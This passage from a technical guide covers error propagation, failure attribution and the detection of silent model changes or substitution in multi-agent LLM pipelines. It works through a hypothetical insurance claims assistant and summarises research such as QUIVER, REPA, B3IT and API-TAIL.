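1. **Choose a distance for each type of output.** For a category, such as "pay" or "refuse", the distance is 0 if the two outputs match and 1 if they don't. For sets, it is 1 minus the share of items in common. Two lists of 20 clauses that share 15 contain 25 different clauses between them, so their distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4. For text, it is the gap between the two embeddings, which grows as the meanings move apart. An output with several fields gets a weighted average of their distances.
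2. **Calculate the sensitivity of each link.** Divide the change in the downstream output by the change in the upstream output, and average this ratio over many pairs of runs. Pairs in which the upstream output barely changed (a distance of 0.01 or less) do not count. A link with an average above 1 is an amplifier, and one with an average below 1 is an absorber.
3. **Calculate how often a change spreads at all.** Take the probability that the downstream output changes when the upstream one does, and subtract the probability that it changes when the upstream one stays the same. Nilayam and Nayak call the result the occurrence-lift.
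4. **Find the thresholds.** In a chain with branches, a small change may send the request down another path. The threshold for a component is the smallest change in its output that has this effect.
5. **Multiply along a path.** If a change doubles at one link and shrinks to a quarter at the next, half of it reaches the end.

In the claims assistant, a rewording at Firm A might change the queries by 0.2, the clauses by 0.4 and the draft by 0.1. The link from queries to clauses would have a ratio of 2, and the link from clauses to draft a ratio of 0.25.

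### Two company systems and a public pipeline

Nilayam and Nayak, who work at ServiceNow, applied the method to two production assistants and a public question-answering pipeline. They set the models' randomness setting to zero and fixed the random seed, but the same request still produced different outputs between runs.

| System | Design | Runs | Pairs of runs that took different paths |
|---|---|---|---|
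| P | Query rewriter, search and a planner that can loop up to five times | 1,500 (500 requests, three times each) | 12.9% |
| Q | A fast and a slow planner, then search, reranking and an answer | 1,497 (209 different requests, giving 24,693 pairs) | 25.1% |
| Public pipeline | Two rounds of query writing and retrieval, then an answer | 1,500 (500 questions, three times each) | 0% |

The last figure follows from the design, since the public pipeline has no branches. Its first query writer strongly affected its second (a ratio of 3.2), but the final answer changed much less than the passages it drew on (0.28). Ratios reached 9.0 in System Q. System P had weaker links, shown below. The classifier labels each request, for example as small talk.

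| Link in System P | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Occurrence-lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter → search | 1.128 | 0.650 | 0.994 |
| Rewriter → planner | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
| Classifier → planner | 0.857 | 0.327 | 0.041 |
| Search → planner | 0.295 | 0.230 | 0.27 |
| Search → answer writer | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.04 |
| Planner → answer writer | 1.069 | 0.537 | 0.14 |

A change in the rewritten query almost always changed the search results, so the lift on that link is close to 1. On the link from the classifier to the planner, the ratio is high but the lift is close to zero. Nilayam and Nayak interpret this combination as a strong effect that seldom occurs. Another possible explanation is that the ratio includes changes the classifier did not cause, since the planner's output changed nearly as often when the classifier's output stayed the same.

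Deliberate changes give better evidence of cause. The researchers swapped the rewriter's prompt in 515 pairs of runs on System P, and 37.5% of the pairs took different paths, almost three times the normal 12.9%. The comparison is not quite fair because the deliberate changes used 115 requests that the researchers had chosen for being close to a branch, and such requests would probably diverge more often than average anyway.

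The rewriter's threshold was estimated at about 0.25. Most prompt swaps changed its output by far more (around 0.7 on average), and few changed it by less than 0.4, so the true threshold may be lower. A developer needs many small perturbations as well as large ones to estimate the threshold reliably.

### Why one path can match the total

To test the fifth step, the researchers multiplied the ratios from System P's rewriter to its final answer and compared the product with the ratio they measured directly. The product was 0.356 and the measured ratio was 0.366. But the rewriter can affect the answer by three routes, and the product covers only one of them:

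- through search and the planner: 1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069 = 0.356
- through search alone: 1.128 × 0.313 = 0.353
- through the planner alone: 0.297 × 1.069 = 0.317

If each ratio measured only the effect of its own link, the three routes together should produce a ratio of about 1.03, almost three times the measured one.

The likely reason is double counting. When the query changes, the search results usually change too, and so does the planner's output. The planner's entire change then counts towards both the query's ratio and the search results' ratio, which is why the two are nearly identical (0.297 and 0.295). Each ratio therefore includes much of the effect of the other routes, and adding all three would count the same change three times.

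The match is also weak evidence for the route the researchers chose, because the product for search alone is almost as close. Nilayam and Nayak say that a path product does not give the total effect when several paths connect two components, and for parallel branches they recommend a regression that separates the contributions. The classifier is a fairer test because it affects the answer only through the planner. Its product was 0.916 and the measured ratio was 0.879, a difference of about 4%. In the claims assistant, Firm A's queries likewise affect the draft only through Firm B's clauses, so multiplying the two ratios would be reasonable.

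### What an average ratio hides

The average ratio can be close to 1 even when few changes pass through a link at about their original size. For example, if eight changes in ten shrink to 0.3 of their size and the other two quadruple, the average is 1.04. In System P, changes rarely kept roughly the same size as they passed through the two amplifiers. Between 52% and 65% shrank, while 12% to 23% grew by more than half, and a few grew about sevenfold.

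The cause is often a cut-off, as when a search service returns only the best-matching passages. Most rewordings of a query barely change the list, but one different word can push a passage over the cut-off and replace several others. The median ratio (0.650 for the link from rewriter to search) is a useful warning, but the developer should also read the pairs with the largest ratios, because those are where an exclusion clause is likely to appear or vanish.

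Very small upstream changes can inflate the average ratio too. In System Q, the link from the fast planner to the reranker has a ratio of 9.0, but the reranker's output differed by only three times as much as the planner's on average (0.54 versus 0.18). An upstream change of 0.02 followed by a downstream change of 0.2 has a ratio of 10, but may matter less to a customer than an upstream change of 0.5 followed by a downstream change of 0.6.

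The labels also depend on the rest of the chain. When the researchers replaced the public pipeline's retriever with an older keyword-based one, three of the pipeline's ten links, all with values close to 1, switched between amplifier and absorber. If Firm B changed its search method, the developer would have to measure these links again.

### Distance is not error

QUIVER measures how much an output changed, not whether it got worse. Changing "We cover damage after 30 days" to "We do not cover damage after 30 days" may shift the text's embedding only slightly, even though it reverses the decision. Rewording a draft that explains the correct decision may shift it much more. In borderline cases on System P, the planner's output changed by only about 0.01 on average, but that was enough to flip a category that decided which component ran next.

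For the same reason, an absorber is not always good. If Firm A improved its queries and the drafts stayed the same, the chain would have absorbed an improvement. For the claims assistant, the developer could give most of the weight to the decision field ("pay", "refuse" or "refer") and separately check how many decisions became wrong.

A similar problem affects QUIVER's measure of how well test data match production. Nilayam and Nayak define the gap as the divergence between the probability distribution of a component's outputs in production and that of the outputs in the next component's test set. But they report average distances between each actual output and the expected output for the same request, ranging from 0.047 for System P's classifier to 0.900 for its search.

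These quantities can give opposite results. Suppose a test set expects the claims assistant to pay 50 claims and refuse 50, but the assistant pays the 50 it should refuse and refuses the 50 it should pay. The expected and actual distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero, but every decision is at the maximum distance from the expected one. A reported gap of 0.696 for the answer writer could therefore come from bad answers, harmless differences in wording or an outdated test set.

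The figures still helped the team find a fault. Three components had unusually large gaps in fields that refer to retrieved passages. The team discovered that someone had raised the number of passages from 10 to 20 without updating the expected answers.

The sensitivity ratios led to a larger change in System Q. The reranker's output varied more than any other component's, but most of that variation did not carry through to the answer (a ratio of 0.34). The team tested the system without the reranker, found that quality did not fall, and left it out, which also saved a model call on each request. A low ratio alone would not have justified removing it, because the answer could also be insensitive to changes in the output of a reranker that reliably puts the one essential passage first. Nilayam and Nayak report that answers improved, but give no figures for quality.

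### REPA: fitting each agent separately

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure errors more directly. Their method, REPA, is for systems in which several language-model agents pass messages to one another. It runs each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, such as a wrong date. A separate observer model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs in four respects: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the source, and relevance.

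The researchers use regression on these scores to fit two sets of numbers for each agent. The first describes how errors in the original question and in other agents' messages combine in the agent's input, and the second describes how much of the change in that input appears in the agent's output. They then follow the order in which the agents run to calculate the effect on the final answer.

The calculation is simple with one kind of error. Suppose the customer's message contains an error of size 1, and the services of Firms A and B together turn it into a change of 0.5 in the clauses. The drafting model's input picks up 0.4 of the error in the message and 0.8 of the change in the clauses:

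0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8

If the model passes on half of any change in its input, the draft changes by 0.4. Unlike a single path product, this calculation adds up the error's effects along every route it can travel. No change counts twice, because the regression divides the change in an agent's input among its sources.

The researchers tested REPA on three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a debate and a vote. They fitted the numbers on one set of questions and used them to predict the effect of planted errors in a second set. They compared REPA with a regression that predicts the final answer directly from the planted error and ignores the agents in between. The table shows averages over the three models.

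| Method | Rank correlation with measured effect | Average error of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| REPA | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Direct regression | 0.47 | 0.25 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the method ordered all the conditions correctly, from least to most affected. REPA is much better at ordering them, but only slightly more accurate at predicting the size of the effect. Across ten subject areas, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions on photosynthesis, it was 0.82, although the average error was 0.39. A developer could use such a model to decide which of several arrangements is most vulnerable, but not to forecast how many claims will be wrong.

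The observer's scores are another weakness. In a separate check, they agreed well with those of two stronger models on factual errors (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but less well on invented content (0.60). The predictions in the table also rest on an earlier scoring procedure, in which the observer was given details of the planted error and told not to treat them as evidence. If those details influenced its scores anyway, the measured effects may partly reflect the details rather than the outputs being scored. Both methods in the table used the same scores, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

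The effect of an error depended heavily on where it entered. When every agent that read the question received the planted factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In the claims assistant, the customer's message goes to both Firm A's model and the drafting model, so an error in it is more dangerous than one that reaches Firm A alone.

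### Using REPA to find and repair a fault

To find a faulty agent, Yu and colleagues measure the decline in each agent's output and subtract the part explained by declines upstream. They suspect the agent with the largest remainder. When they disabled the first agent in a test, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that ignored what happened upstream. False alarms fell from 23% to 5%.

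They then disabled agents in different positions and used each method to choose one agent whose original prompt would be restored. Accuracy was 0.17 with the faults in place and rose to 0.31 when they used REPA to choose the agent, close to the undamaged system's 0.32. In another experiment, they used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process and suppliers charge for).

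These faults were easy to recognise because a disabled agent returned only a notice that its output was unavailable. A search service that misses one clause still returns a normal-looking list. The method also compared each faulty run with a healthy run of the same question, which a developer investigating a new failure may not have.

REPA requires the full input and output of every agent in both runs, and a way to plant an error at a chosen point. The developer of the claims assistant can record what passes between the firms but not what happens inside either firm's service. The developer could treat each firm's whole service as one agent and fit that agent's response from paired requests. This would probably take a modest number of measurements, because in a related test of how stable such estimates are, most of the improvement came within the first 100 per agent. But the fitted response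 could not locate a fault inside Firm B's service, and it would be accurate only until Firm B next changed that service.

### Three ways to assign blame

In their study of self-driving cars, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish primary errors from propagated ones. A primary error is a component's failure on a good input, such as missing a pedestrian in a clear image, while a propagated error is a failure caused by a bad input. Logs do not label errors as primary or propagated, so a wrong draft from the claims assistant looks the same whether the model misread the exclusion or never received it.

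**Perturbing inputs and counting broken rules.** In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) change the input to a chain and check which components break rules about what should stay the same, so they don't need to know the right answer. For example, if they add fog to a photograph, an object detector should not report objects that were absent from the clear version. They repeat this for many inputs and perturbations. A component's score is the share of failed runs in which it broke one of its rules. Dividing that score by the total for all components gives the component's share of the blame.

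The paper applies this method to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. In this system, a detector finds objects and passes some of them to specialised classifiers. The detector scored higher than both classifiers that ran, for all ten kinds of image corruption. Under fog, it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the classifier that reads speed signs and 0.10 for the one that reads main signals. The paper presents these scores as shares of blame, but for most kinds of corruption they do not add up to 1, so they are better read as a ranking.

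Chowdhury and D'Souza say that the scores show correlation rather than cause. If a foggy image makes the detector misplace a sign and the classifier then misreads it, both components receive a mark. The method also counts a run as failed if any component breaks a rule, even if the final output is fine. In the claims assistant, it could therefore assign a lot of blame to harmless changes in Firm B's clause list.

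**Replacing a step.** In *AgenTracer*, Zhang et al. (2026) look for the faulty step in a failed run by replacing an agent's action with a corrected one and letting the rest of the run continue. They identify the faulty step as the earliest one whose correction turns the failure into a success. They also plant faults in successful runs, so they already know which step is faulty. They used the labelled failures from both methods to train a small model to find the faulty step from the record of a run alone. According to *AgenTracer*, feedback from this model improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

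Replacement gives the strongest evidence of the three methods, but it takes the most work because someone has to supply the corrected output and the later components have to run again. A single successful rerun proves little, because the original chain might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction.

A developer can give a language model the log of a failed run, known as a trace, and ask which component failed and at which step. This costs little and doesn't require rerunning the system.

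### How accurate the readers are

Researchers score a reader of traces on two measures. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs for which it names the right component. Step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step, which is harder because a component may act many times in one run. The table gives results from two sets of failed runs.

| Failed runs | What the model had | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
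|---|---|---|---|
| 184 runs (Who&When) | The agents' outputs, read step by step | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| 220 runs (TraceElephant) | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Same 220 runs | Full record, including every input | 66% | 30% |
| Same 220 runs | Full record and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

The top row comes from *DeFA* (October 2026), which tested this simple reading method with three models. Their answers were within three steps of the correct step about 60% of the time, which is still useful to an engineer because it narrows a long log to a few entries. *AgenTracer* reports lower figures for general-purpose reasoning models, mostly below 10%. It also reports that its own trained model beat large commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

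The other rows come from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded everything each component received, including prompts and earlier messages, and then hid parts of the record. Hiding the inputs and the system description lowered step accuracy from 30% to 17%. An output alone doesn't show whether a component reasoned badly or lacked the information it needed. In at least 21% of the Who&When cases, the researchers judged that a developer could not reliably assign blame from the outputs.

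These tests also gave the model the correct final answer. Without it, step accuracy with the full record was 26%. Early mistakes can be particularly hard to find, which is a problem for a developer whose suppliers come first in the chain. In one of the three systems, the model located 52% of the faults in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, possibly because the effects of a poor early plan don't show until much later.

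Some benchmarks may make the readers look better than they are. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the errors that turn success into failure, which makes its labels dependable. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that let simple predictors match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps. On a second benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on injected errors, and it did worse on failures the agents had produced themselves.

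Keeping only harmful errors also leaves out the errors that a system absorbs, which may be the majority. *VERSE* (2026) injected 3,868 single faults into successful agent runs, and 35.7% made the run fail. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failure 44% to 50% of the time, while faults in the context caused it 6.7% of the time. Two faults together caused failure in 81% of runs. When a chain absorbs most single faults, developers may therefore blame the component changed last for a failure that also required an older fault elsewhere.

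### When a supplier's part is a black box

None of these methods lets a developer see inside a supplier's service, but those that need only its inputs and outputs can still show whether the service as a whole is at fault.

| Method | What the developer needs | With a closed supplier |
|---|---|---|
| QUIVER's ratios | Outputs of each component over repeated runs | Works between firms, not inside them |
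| REPA | Inputs and outputs of each agent in paired runs, with a planted error | Works if each service counts as one agent |
| SETA | Altered inputs, and rules for what should stay the same | Works, but shows only correlation |
| Replacing a step | A corrected output and a rerun of everything after it | Works at the points where data pass between firms |
| Reading the trace | A full record, including hidden prompts | Works poorly, because part of the record is missing |

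Replacement suits the claims assistant best. Suppose the insurer has wrongly paid for the damaged ceiling because the exclusion for empty homes never reached the drafting model. The developer could investigate as follows:

1. **Check the test.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the software environment before blaming an agent. A claims handler confirms that the policy really does exclude this damage.
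2. **Repeat the failure.** Run the stored clauses through the drafting model five times without changing them. If it recommends payment every time, the error is not a chance result.
3. **Replace the clauses.** Add the missing exclusion and run the model five more times. If it now refuses the claim each time, the fault lies upstream. If it still recommends payment, the model has a fault of its own.
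4. **Replace the queries.** Write a query that mentions the six-week absence and send it to Firm B's service. If the exclusion comes back, Firm A's query was inadequate. If it does not, the fault is probably in Firm B's search or index.

The fourth step also needs a control, because Firm B may have updated its index since the failure. The developer should resend Firm A's original query on the same day as the live test. If that query now returns the exclusion too, the developer can no longer use the live test to explain the original failure and would need Firm B's records.

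Even a clear result may not show which firm was at fault. Suppose the better query retrieves the exclusion, but Firm B could also have found it with the original query by always searching the policy's list of exclusions. Then either firm could have prevented the loss. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible causes, and that an analysis should list them with reasons instead of choosing one.

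Some definitions of blame do choose a single component. Chen and colleagues assign blame to the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, that component is responsible. By this rule, the insurer's employee would be at fault if checking the full policy was part of the job, but both suppliers would still have just as much reason to improve their services. The researchers' own experts agreed only moderately on which step was decisive before they discussed the uncertain cases (0.64 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

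In a contract dispute, the developer needs a record of what each firm received and returned more than it needs a single culprit. Suppliers could help by putting identifying traces in the text itself. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes adding these traces during generation, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote what even if the logs are gone. Without such traces, some cases will stay unresolved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends marking them as such and naming the missing observation, which here might be "Firm B's ranking of the clauses for this query". The developer can then request that record under rule R14 of the contract, if the firms agree to extend the rule to single failures.

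## Detecting unannounced changes in a supplier's model or data

A developer who traces a wrong payment to Firm A's queries will want to know whether Firm A's model has always written such queries or started last week. If Firm A announced no change, the only evidence is in the model's responses. The developer may have three questions about these responses, each requiring a different comparison.

| Question | Compare today's responses with |
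|---|---|
| Has the model changed since last week? | The same service's responses from last week |
| Is it the model that the supplier advertises? | Responses from a copy that the developer trusts |
| Does the change matter to this application? | The results that the application needs |

Testing whether a service has changed does not establish whether it runs the advertised model or whether a change matters. A service that has run a cheaper substitute since the developer signed up will pass every test for recent change. A supplier that moves to new hardware may alter its responses slightly without affecting any claim.

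### Why identical requests get different responses

A test that only checked whether two responses matched would constantly raise false alarms. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities also fluctuate, because computers round the results of calculations and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. That order can vary with the type of chip and with the other customers' requests that a server is processing at the same time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw each token's probability fluctuate around a steady average.

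Differences between providers are larger. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two open models on their own machines and through several commercial services, with the randomness turned off. Over 100 questions, the services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. The tests below therefore compare many responses to check whether they differ by more than the usual variation.

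### Tests that read a single token

Some services report the logarithms of the highest token probabilities along with the text. Log probability tracking uses these numbers. The developer repeatedly sends the same one-letter prompt, asks for one token of output, and does the following:

1. Average each token's log probability over last week's responses, and again over this week's.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic.
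3. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups and recalculate the statistic, many times over. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, raise an alarm.

The cut-off in step 3 sets the false-alarm rate, here 1%.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, comparing ten responses from the original model with ten from the altered one. The method had a 0.915 chance of rating a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It could detect fine-tuning (further training) that consisted of a single step on one example. It did worse on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the model's parameters much less. One request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but at that rate the developer needs ten hours to collect ten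 new responses.

This test requires log probabilities, but only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that returned none in March 2025. A provider can also obstruct the method by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter.

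Where a service returns only text, the developer can look for prompts on which two tokens tie as the model's most likely output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs and their method B3IT. At a temperature of zero (the setting for least randomness), both tied tokens turn up in the responses, and the slightest change to the model can break the tie and make one of them disappear. When a single token is clearly the most likely, the model returns it every time, even after a small change. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes grows without limit for tied tokens and vanishes where one token is most likely.

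To find border inputs, the developer sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different tokens. This worked on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial services, depending on how thoroughly the researchers searched. The developer then collects 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs. Every later test sends each input three times and compares each token's share of the responses with its share in the reference set, scoring the difference from 0 (none) to 1 (no overlap). An hourly test of 15 requests costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. This method, B3IT, scored 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, while the next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at that cost.

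Three responses to one border input are weak evidence that a model has changed. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will return the same token all three times in a quarter of tests, which looks the same as a broken tie. This would happen on all five inputs at once in only about one test in 1,000, so the developer should base the alarm on the average over all five.

### Comparing whole answers

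Some services accept neither a one-letter prompt nor a temperature setting. If Firm A sells a finished query writer, the developer can only send it customers' messages and read the queries that come back. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that suits this case. It measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then adds the average similarity among the old answers to the average among the new ones, and subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. The result is close to zero if nothing has changed. Shuffling the answers between the old and new groups shows how large a value chance can produce.

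With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models with lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time when the model had been trained on just one pass through 1,000 examples. An audit cost less than $1.

The test is less sensitive when it uses whole answers, because they contain much more random variation than token probabilities. It scored 0.67 on the 290 altered models. Cai and colleagues found that it detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better on a larger model, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

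### Comparing with a trusted local copy

To check that a supplier runs the advertised model, the developer needs a genuine copy for comparison. This is possible only when the model's creator has published its parameters.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check whether a supplier's model matches a local copy. They send 100 ordinary prompts to the supplier once each and generate 100 answers to each prompt locally. They score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words were, then rank the supplier's answer against the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks across all the prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest. They check for departures from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard method, and flag a difference at the 5% significance level.

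The researchers averaged the detection rate over every possible share of substituted answers, from none to all. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions. When they ran the genuine model on a different type of chip, the test flagged it 6% to 9% of the time, somewhat more than the intended 5%.

Honest providers may change more than the hardware. They also set their own temperature, ignore unlikely tokens, penalise repeated words, store the model at lower precision or add a default system prompt, often without saying so. The four-step audit in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that such choices tend to affect all the answers, whereas a provider that sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model produces a few very odd ones.

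1. Collect 200 answers from the supplier. Score each by how surprising it is to the local copy, compared with what that copy would expect of its own answers, in standard deviations.
2. Find the single temperature at which the 200 scores average out as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, run the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations, find the count that each exceeds in only 5% of audits, and take the highest.

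In the four set-ups the researchers tried, the threshold was between five and eight odd answers out of 200. The false alarm rate depended on which configurations the audit included. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the audit wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time in one set-up. With the penalties included, the rate was at most 6.9% on all 26 ordinary honest services.

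The audit detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. One service that ran it escaped detection at least 93% of the time on long answers, even when the old release handled a quarter of the requests. In 79% to 99% of trials, the audit also flagged an honest service that openly adds its own system prompt, so an alarm justifies asking the supplier for an explanation but does not prove fraud.

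The table compares the five tests. Costs are in US dollars.

| Test | Requests | Cost | Smallest change it detects well | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 10 before, 10 after | $0.14 a year at one request an hour | One step of fine-tuning | Set by the developer |
| B3IT | 15, after a one-off search | $2.20 a year for hourly tests | About one step of fine-tuning | About 0.1% if all five ties must break |
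| Model equality testing | 250 | Under $1 per audit | Lower precision in larger models | Set at 5% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | API fees, plus 10,000 local answers | 4-bit precision, in most requests | 6–9% measured |
| API-TAIL | 200 | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics processor | Another model in 10% of requests | At most 6.9% |

A developer using a closed model has no copy to compare it with. Cai and colleagues suggest that suppliers run models inside trusted hardware, which can certify to a customer what software and parameters it is using. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the server's text output by less than 3%. But the supplier has to install the hardware, and the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

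### What monitoring of live services has found

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. All but three affected open models, whose users might expect stability because the parameters are public. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

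The 37 changes counted are probably only the larger ones. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the statistic passed 1.0, meaning a typical token's probability had moved by a factor of about 2.7, and also exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning in laboratory tests, but a developer who applies so strict a rule loses much of that sensitivity.

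B3IT detected changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days. One matched an entry in the changelog of the provider Together AI. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Developers who read the changelog would have known about the switch, but the model name in their software stayed the same.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 services offering four Llama models with the originals, run from their published parameters. Eleven services gave significantly different answers, and some differed from the original more than a completely different model would have. These tests can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that a comparison of whole answers flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service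 21% of the time.

### The cost of frequent testing

A developer who tests a service every hour with a 1% false-alarm rate runs 720 tests in a 30-day month and can expect about seven false alarms, or 88 over a year. If real changes are as rare as in the survey of 189 services, about one alarm in 100 will be real, and the engineers will soon stop reading the alarms.

The simplest remedy is to confirm every alarm with a second test on fresh requests before telling anyone. If the two tests are independent, both will give a false alarm only about once in 10,000 hours, or every 14 months. Requiring confirmation makes detection slightly less sensitive. A test that catches a given change 90% of the time will catch it twice in a row 81% of the time, but if the change lasts, tests an hour later can still catch it.

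Tests that share a small, unrepresentative reference sample are not independent, because every new response will look unusual. The developer should collect a large reference sample, spread over several days and times of day. Tests on overlapping windows are not independent either. If the developer collects one response an hour and tests the last 24 each time, two consecutive tests share 23 responses.

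A developer can also wait to see whether the change lasts. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the responses had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. This is reasonable for a survey, but an insurer could pay many excluded claims in four days. The claims assistant's developer should test whether the change matters as soon as an alarm is confirmed.

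### Using a probe set to judge an alarm

A probe set is a fixed set of inputs that the developer sends repeatedly to a supplier's component. To check Firm A's model, the developer could take 200 customer messages from past claims, including 50 in which one detail, such as a six-week absence, decides the claim. For each message, software checks whether the developer's three assumptions from the hazard analysis hold. One of these is that the queries include any period of absence.

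Some changes in the queries will be harmless. If Firm A's model starts writing "vacant property" instead of "unoccupied home", the developer can send both queries to Firm B's service on the same day and check whether they return the same exclusion. Before relying on the set, the developer should run it several times in one week to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

| Statistical test | Probe set | What to do |
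|---|---|---|
| Confirmed alarm | Worse | Send affected claims to the employee, ask Firm A what changed, and re-test as for an announced replacement |
| Confirmed alarm | No worse | Record the date, collect a new reference sample, and try a larger set of claims |
| No alarm | Worse | Repeat the probe set; if the result holds, look for a change that a single token does not reveal |
| No alarm | No worse | Carry on |

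The third row is the reason to run the probe set every week or so, even without an alarm. For example, a provider might make its model end answers sooner at busy times. This would leave the opening token unchanged but could cut off the query that mentions the absence.

A model can change and still score almost the same on the probe set. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A good result also does not show that every claim is safe, since Anthropic's own tests also failed to catch the Claude Code bug of March 2026. Developers should therefore add a case to the probe set for each complaint that turns out to be justified.

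A dishonest provider could also recognise fixed inputs and send only those to the genuine model, while an honest one might return answers stored from earlier runs. The developer can guard against both by adding 20 recent claims to each run and checking whether the results for these claims differ from the rest.

### Monitoring a retriever

Firm B's service returns lists of clauses, which the developer can compare directly. Every week, the developer sends the same 100 stored queries and calculates the share of clauses each new list has in common with the old one, as QUIVER does. Because the queries are stored, changes at Firm A don't affect the result. The developer also sends each query twice on the same day to measure how much overlap is normal.

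A low overlap may occur because either the search or the documents have changed. To tell which, the developer can direct half of the queries at old policy versions that the insurer will never revise. If the lists for these policies change, Firm B has altered its search or its index. If the lists for current policies do not change after the insurer publishes a revision, the index is probably out of date.

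Average overlap can hide a single important change. If a list of 12 clauses loses only the exclusion for empty homes, the overlap is still 11/12, or 92%. For each query, the developer should also record whether the deciding clause was returned and in what position.

Document age needs a separate check. If Firm B keeps to the contract, each clause carries the date it took effect, which the developer can compare with the insurer's register of current versions. The developer can then measure the share of clauses that a later version has replaced, and the number of days between a revision and its first appearance in the search results. These figures are more informative than the average age of all clauses, because a clause from 2015 may still be in force. If the insurer publishes something every week but the newest date in Firm B's responses stays the same for three weeks, the index has stopped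 updating.

The same approach works for Firm C's filter. The developer sends it 100 fixed drafts, half of which contain invented personal data, and counts how many of each half the filter blocks.

### What a fixed version identifier guarantees

A developer can prevent some silent changes by requesting a fixed version by name. For Claude models from the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic promises in its documentation that each model name refers to a single snapshot, whose parameters and configuration it does not update. Some shorter names for earlier models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, point to the latest dated version. OpenAI also uses gpt-5.6 as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. The developer has to check the rule for each name, since a name without a date can be either a fixed version or an alias that the supplier can point to a different version.

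Moving from one dated version of a model to another can matter even if the supplier considers the change minor. OpenAI classes differences between versions in how a model responds to prompts as "backwards-compatible", according to a copy of its API reference on the site of Apidog, a maker of software tools. The reference recommends that customers use fixed versions and run their own evaluations.

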